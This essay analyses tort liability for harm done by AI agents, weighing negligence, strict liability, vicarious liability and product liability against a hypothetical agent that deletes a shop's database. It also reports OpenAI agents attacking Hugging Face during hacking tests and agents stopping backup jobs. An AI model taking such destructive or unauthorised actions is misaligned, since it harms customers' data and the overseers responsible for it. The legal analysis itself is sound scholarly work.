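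The award is not final. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn it, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July supporting Tesla. The brief asks the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Tesla has argued that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation itself. The appeal appeared to be still pending in early December 2026.

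The trade association NetChoice, which joined another brief for Tesla, objects that the award applies current industry standards to a 2019 crash. If so, that is a serious error, for the reason Denning gave in *Roe*. The objection seems stronger against the one-week lockout than against the claimants' other main theory, that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Moore pointed to evidence that at least two other manufacturers had already restricted their systems by 2019.

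### How a claim against a deployer differs

*Benavides* was a product liability case, and only the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims went to trial, according to the case-summary site Midpage (2025). The design claim was for strict liability, so the claimants had to show that the car was unreasonably dangerous but not that Tesla had been careless. The hosting company sells a service, so the shop has to prove that the company fell below the standard of care.

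In Florida, a product's malfunction in normal use can support an inference that it was defective. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeal court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded. The only equivalent for a customer suing a deployer is *res ipsa loquitur*, which has stricter conditions.

The shop could bring a product claim against the developer, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Product law also usually excludes purely financial loss, so the shop would again need the court to treat its data as property.

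For these reasons, the split between McGee and Tesla is a poor guide to how a jury would divide blame between a deployer and a developer. The hosting company resembles McGee because it chose to rely on an automated system and was supposed to supervise it. But it also resembles Tesla because it designed the conditions under which its engineers supervised the system. A jury could fault it on both grounds.

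## What if harm happens despite reasonable care?

The hosting company could do everything negligence law requires and still destroy a customer's data. When it uses the new agent for 8,000 tasks a year and keeps separate backups, it has taken every precaution worth its cost under the Hand formula, but it still expects to lose a database permanently about once in 500 years. A thousand such companies would together lose about two databases a year. Each affected customer would lose $5 million and could recover nothing in negligence, because nobody was careless.

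Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, an October 2026 article for lawyers, that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties, AI companies and the businesses that use agents must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* says more bluntly that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. Three existing legal rules could make a company pay even if it was not at fault, but the shop would struggle to use any of them.

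| Rule | What the shop would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Running the agent is uncommon, and highly dangerous even with care | Many ordinary businesses use agents |
| Vicarious liability | The agent is like an employee and behaved carelessly | Software cannot commit a tort |
| Product liability | The company supplied a defective product | The company used the agent itself |

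### Abnormally dangerous activities

Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. Someone who uses dynamite must pay for the damage it causes, even if she set the charge carefully. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The older Restatement (Second) made common usage one of six factors for the judge to weigh, but under the newer version, Ramakrishnan notes, common usage rules out this kind of strict liability.

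Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. "Ultrahazardous" is an older word for abnormally dangerous.

The hosting company's agent is a poor candidate for strict liability. Its backups reduce the expected loss to $10,000 a year, which is too little to be a highly significant risk. The Restatement also defines physical harm as harm to people, land or tangible things, so lost data may not count. And as more businesses adopt agents, it becomes harder to call their use uncommon, even if the agents become more dangerous.

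According to Ramakrishnan, courts have generally refused to apply this rule to those who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. That protects developers but not deployers, who are users. The rule fits OpenAI's July tests better than the hosting company's database maintenance, since few companies set hundreds of agents to work on hacking tasks with the usual filters off. But the known harm was unauthorised access to computers and data, which again may not count as physical harm. OpenAI could also argue that better isolation might have prevented the attack, which would make the case one of ordinary negligence, though that argument could then be used against it.

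### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil is a leading advocate of strict liability for developers of advanced AI and would also have courts interpret foreseeability broadly. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that existing law does too little to hold AI companies accountable for what their systems do.

Ramakrishnan summarizes the main argument of Weil's July 2026 draft. Weil argues that negligence law examines individual precautions, so it cannot hold a company liable for choosing to carry on a dangerous activity if the company does so carefully. Some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", and Weil argues that in those cases a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken. Weil also thinks claimants will have trouble proving causation, because they must show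 that more testing would have prevented the injury.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. American courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it argued that it could not have made its model any safer. Ramakrishnan also notes that courts often let a jury decide causation on fairly weak evidence once carelessness is clear.

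This is a good answer when a company should not have released or used the system. It does not help the shop, because the hosting company was right to use the agent. By the earlier figures, switching from engineers to the agent cut the expected loss by $800,000 a year, even before the company added backups. A sensible jury would not call that decision careless, so the shop would still bear the loss.

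### Agents as employees

An employer is *vicariously liable* for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them with great care. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who says the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He reasons that if a company hired people to write its summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes.

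A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers. Like *Moffatt*, though, that case was about what a company had told people, so a court might hesitate to extend it to an agent that deletes things.

A strong argument for the employee analogy is that, without it, a company can escape some of its liability just by replacing people with software. If an engineer at the hosting company carelessly deleted the shop's database, the company would owe the shop compensation, however good its hiring and training. If an AI agent made the same mistake and the company had taken reasonable care, the shop would get nothing.

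The difficulty is that an employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court would have to imagine the agent as a person and decide whether that person was careless, which requires a comparison:

- **With a careful engineer.** She would have watched the database for longer than ten minutes before deleting it, so the company would pay.
- **With other agents.** If most of them would have made the same mistake, the company would pay nothing.

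The comparison with an engineer seems closer to the purpose of the rule. Under that comparison, the company would pay for mistakes that a careful person would have avoided, even if its agent made far fewer mistakes overall, but employers of excellent engineers already face the same liability. Ramakrishnan regards such proposals as strict liability in substance, because the company pays without being at fault. Legal work on them is also at an early stage. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), which applies the law of principals and agents to language models, describes itself as an initial attempt.

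*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a framework from three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that compares AI systems to animals, based on how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is a Pomeranian, and a high-risk one is a pit bull. A system that nobody controls is a fox if the risk is low and a wolf if it is high. Farrar treats the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, which seems wrong because OpenAI built the agents and was running them.

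The hosting company's agent has an owner, so the framework shows who should answer for it but not whether the owner must pay even if the owner was not at fault. Under American animal law, an owner who knows, or has reason to know, that an animal has dangerous tendencies unusual for its kind is strictly liable for physical harm that results from them. By analogy, a company that had read in a system card that its model was unusually prone to stopping backup jobs would have to pay if the agent did so and someone was hurt, whatever precautions the company had taken. This rule would give companies another reason not to read system cards closely, although they would gain less from not reading them because the rule also covers owners who had reason to know of the danger.

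### Product liability and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for injuries the defect causes. A claimant hurt by a badly assembled product does not have to prove carelessness, but most complaints about AI concern its design, where liability is often less strict. According to *How Should AI Liability Work*, the Restatement adopted a test for design defects in 1998 that weighs risk against utility, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Some states instead consider how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be.

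The best-known American ruling on whether an AI system is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on its chatbot app. The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote.

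In 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

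Conway's distinction would suit many claims about agents, because an agent that deletes a database does harm by acting, not by expressing an idea. But Character Technologies supplied its app to the public, whereas the hosting company ran its agent on its own systems. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies only to a sale or distribution, so it does not cover a company's internal use of a model. Negligence is therefore the main route to compensation from most deployers.

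An American deployer can become a seller by supplying its agent to others. If the hosting company packaged the agent as an app for shops to install, a shop could bring a product liability claim over a defect in the app. If the company sold another firm's agent under its own brand, courts could treat the company as the manufacturer.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly classifies software and AI as products, as *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Under the directive, a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it does any of the following:

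- It puts its own name or trademark on an agent that another company made.
- It substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service.
- It develops an agent for its own use.

The provision on own use goes further than American law and might cover the hosting company, which built its agent by connecting a model it bought to its own administrative tools. The company could argue that it only configured someone else's product. Courts will have to decide how much assembly counts as development. A company that switches on a finished agent and gives it instructions is probably not a manufacturer.

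Even if the hosting company were one, the shop could not use the directive. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. The clinic's patient could claim for her injury. She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. The court would presume a defect if the company refused to disclose relevant evidence or if the agent had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

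In most member states, the company could still defend itself by proving that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. This resembles the anaesthetist's excuse in *Roe* but is much harder to establish, because Dr Graham needed to know only what competent anaesthetists knew.

### How each rule affects the use of an agent

Once the hosting company has separate backups, each task carries a small remaining risk:

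1/200,000 × 5% × $5,000,000 = $1.25

The company's customers bear that $1.25 under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability. Suppose the company's 8,000 tasks differ in how much they are worth to it after running costs.

| Tasks a year | Worth to the company, per task | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 urgent | $20 | Runs them | Runs them |
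| 2,000 routine | $3 | Runs them | Runs them |
| 1,000 optional | $0.40 | Runs them | Drops them |

Under negligence, the company runs all 8,000 tasks, and its customers bear an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company drops the optional tasks because the expected claims from each one exceed its value, and it expects to pay $8,750 a year in claims from the rest.

The company takes the same precautions on each task under either rule. It buys the backups because they prevent far more loss than they cost. Even under strict liability, it doesn't buy the $40,000 review system, because the system would prevent less than $8,000 a year in claims. Strict liability does change how much the company uses its agent and who pays for the remaining accidents.

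In principle, a jury could find that running a 40-cent task at a risk of $1.25 was careless. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely examine such choices, citing the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. After an accident, lawyers would ask about the hosting company's backups, but probably nobody would ask whether the task had been worth doing.

Judges have long seen the appeal of making people pay for the harm their activities cause. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English case about a traction engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack, Lord Justice Bramwell said that if a machine's profits could not cover the damage it did, its use "ought to be suppressed".

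That reasoning assumes that the owner receives all of the machine's benefits. Dropping the optional tasks saves society $850 a year if only the company gains from them. But if each task also saves online shoppers $2 worth of waiting, the tasks are worth doing, and dropping them costs society $1,150 a year. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for general-purpose AI, which is likely to benefit many people who pay nothing for it. Weil would subsidize such benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a useful but risky capability, and that no government is likely to administer a separate subsidy for each capability.

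### Whether a high standard is strict liability under another name

Critics of *Burnie* thought that a duty of care amounting to a guarantee of safety was strict liability in disguise. They could make the same objection to a standard that requires more precautions with every new model. A fair test is whether some level of precaution would let the company win. The hosting company reaches that level once it has working backups, because each further precaution would cost more than the harm it would prevent. A stronger model may change that level, but the company can still reach it.

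The objection applies more strongly to what juries may do in practice. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. In the earlier example of 1,000 hosts, the 900 careful ones together permanently lost 1.8 databases a year. If jurors treated every such loss as proof of carelessness, those hosts would pay as they would under strict liability, despite their good records.

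Ramakrishnan would deliberately move negligence closer to strict liability. When a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be theft if a person did it, Ramakrishnan would let jurors infer carelessness without further evidence, and might require the developer to prove that it had taken care. The developer could still avoid liability by showing that it had. If courts applied the same rule to deployers, the hosting company would have to produce its restore tests and access settings, and it would not be liable if they were good enough.

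### The case for keeping negligence

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability, the standard for dynamite users and lion tamers, to every AI harm. One reason to agree is that negligence law gives people inside a company a legal argument for taking care. Ramakrishnan observes that a company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing and safeguards will give the company some protection in court. Under strict liability, they could say only that these measures would reduce accidents.

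That protection matters most when a company could not pay for the harm. Suppose the hosting company has $4 million in assets. Under strict liability, it would go bankrupt whether the agent destroyed one $5 million database or ten, so it has little financial reason to pay for a rate limit that would stop the agent after the first. Under negligence, the rate limit might save the company by showing that it took reasonable care. Compulsory insurance would weaken this argument for negligence, because an insurer would charge more for an agent that could destroy ten databases.

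A negligence rule also gives a company a better reason to keep logs than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a log would mainly help prove in court that the agent caused the harm, so a cynical company might prefer not to have one. The same log could also help prove that the company was careful, which matters under negligence.

Courts can also adjust negligence law as they learn more. They can find that no duty exists where liability would suppress something valuable, or ease the claimant's burden of proof where a system has plainly malfunctioned. It is harder to decide in advance which systems are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw a clear line between a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself and one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code.

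None of this helps the clinic's patient much if the hosting company was careful. She did not choose the agent, and she cannot spread the cost of her injury as a business can. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies hoping to profit from AI. The hosting company could give its customers the same protection by promising in its contracts to pay for any permanent data loss, whether or not it was at fault. This would cost an expected $10,000 a year, which is less than it spends on backups. But the patient has no contract with the company, so under American negligence law she would have to rely on her own insurance or on a claim against someone else.
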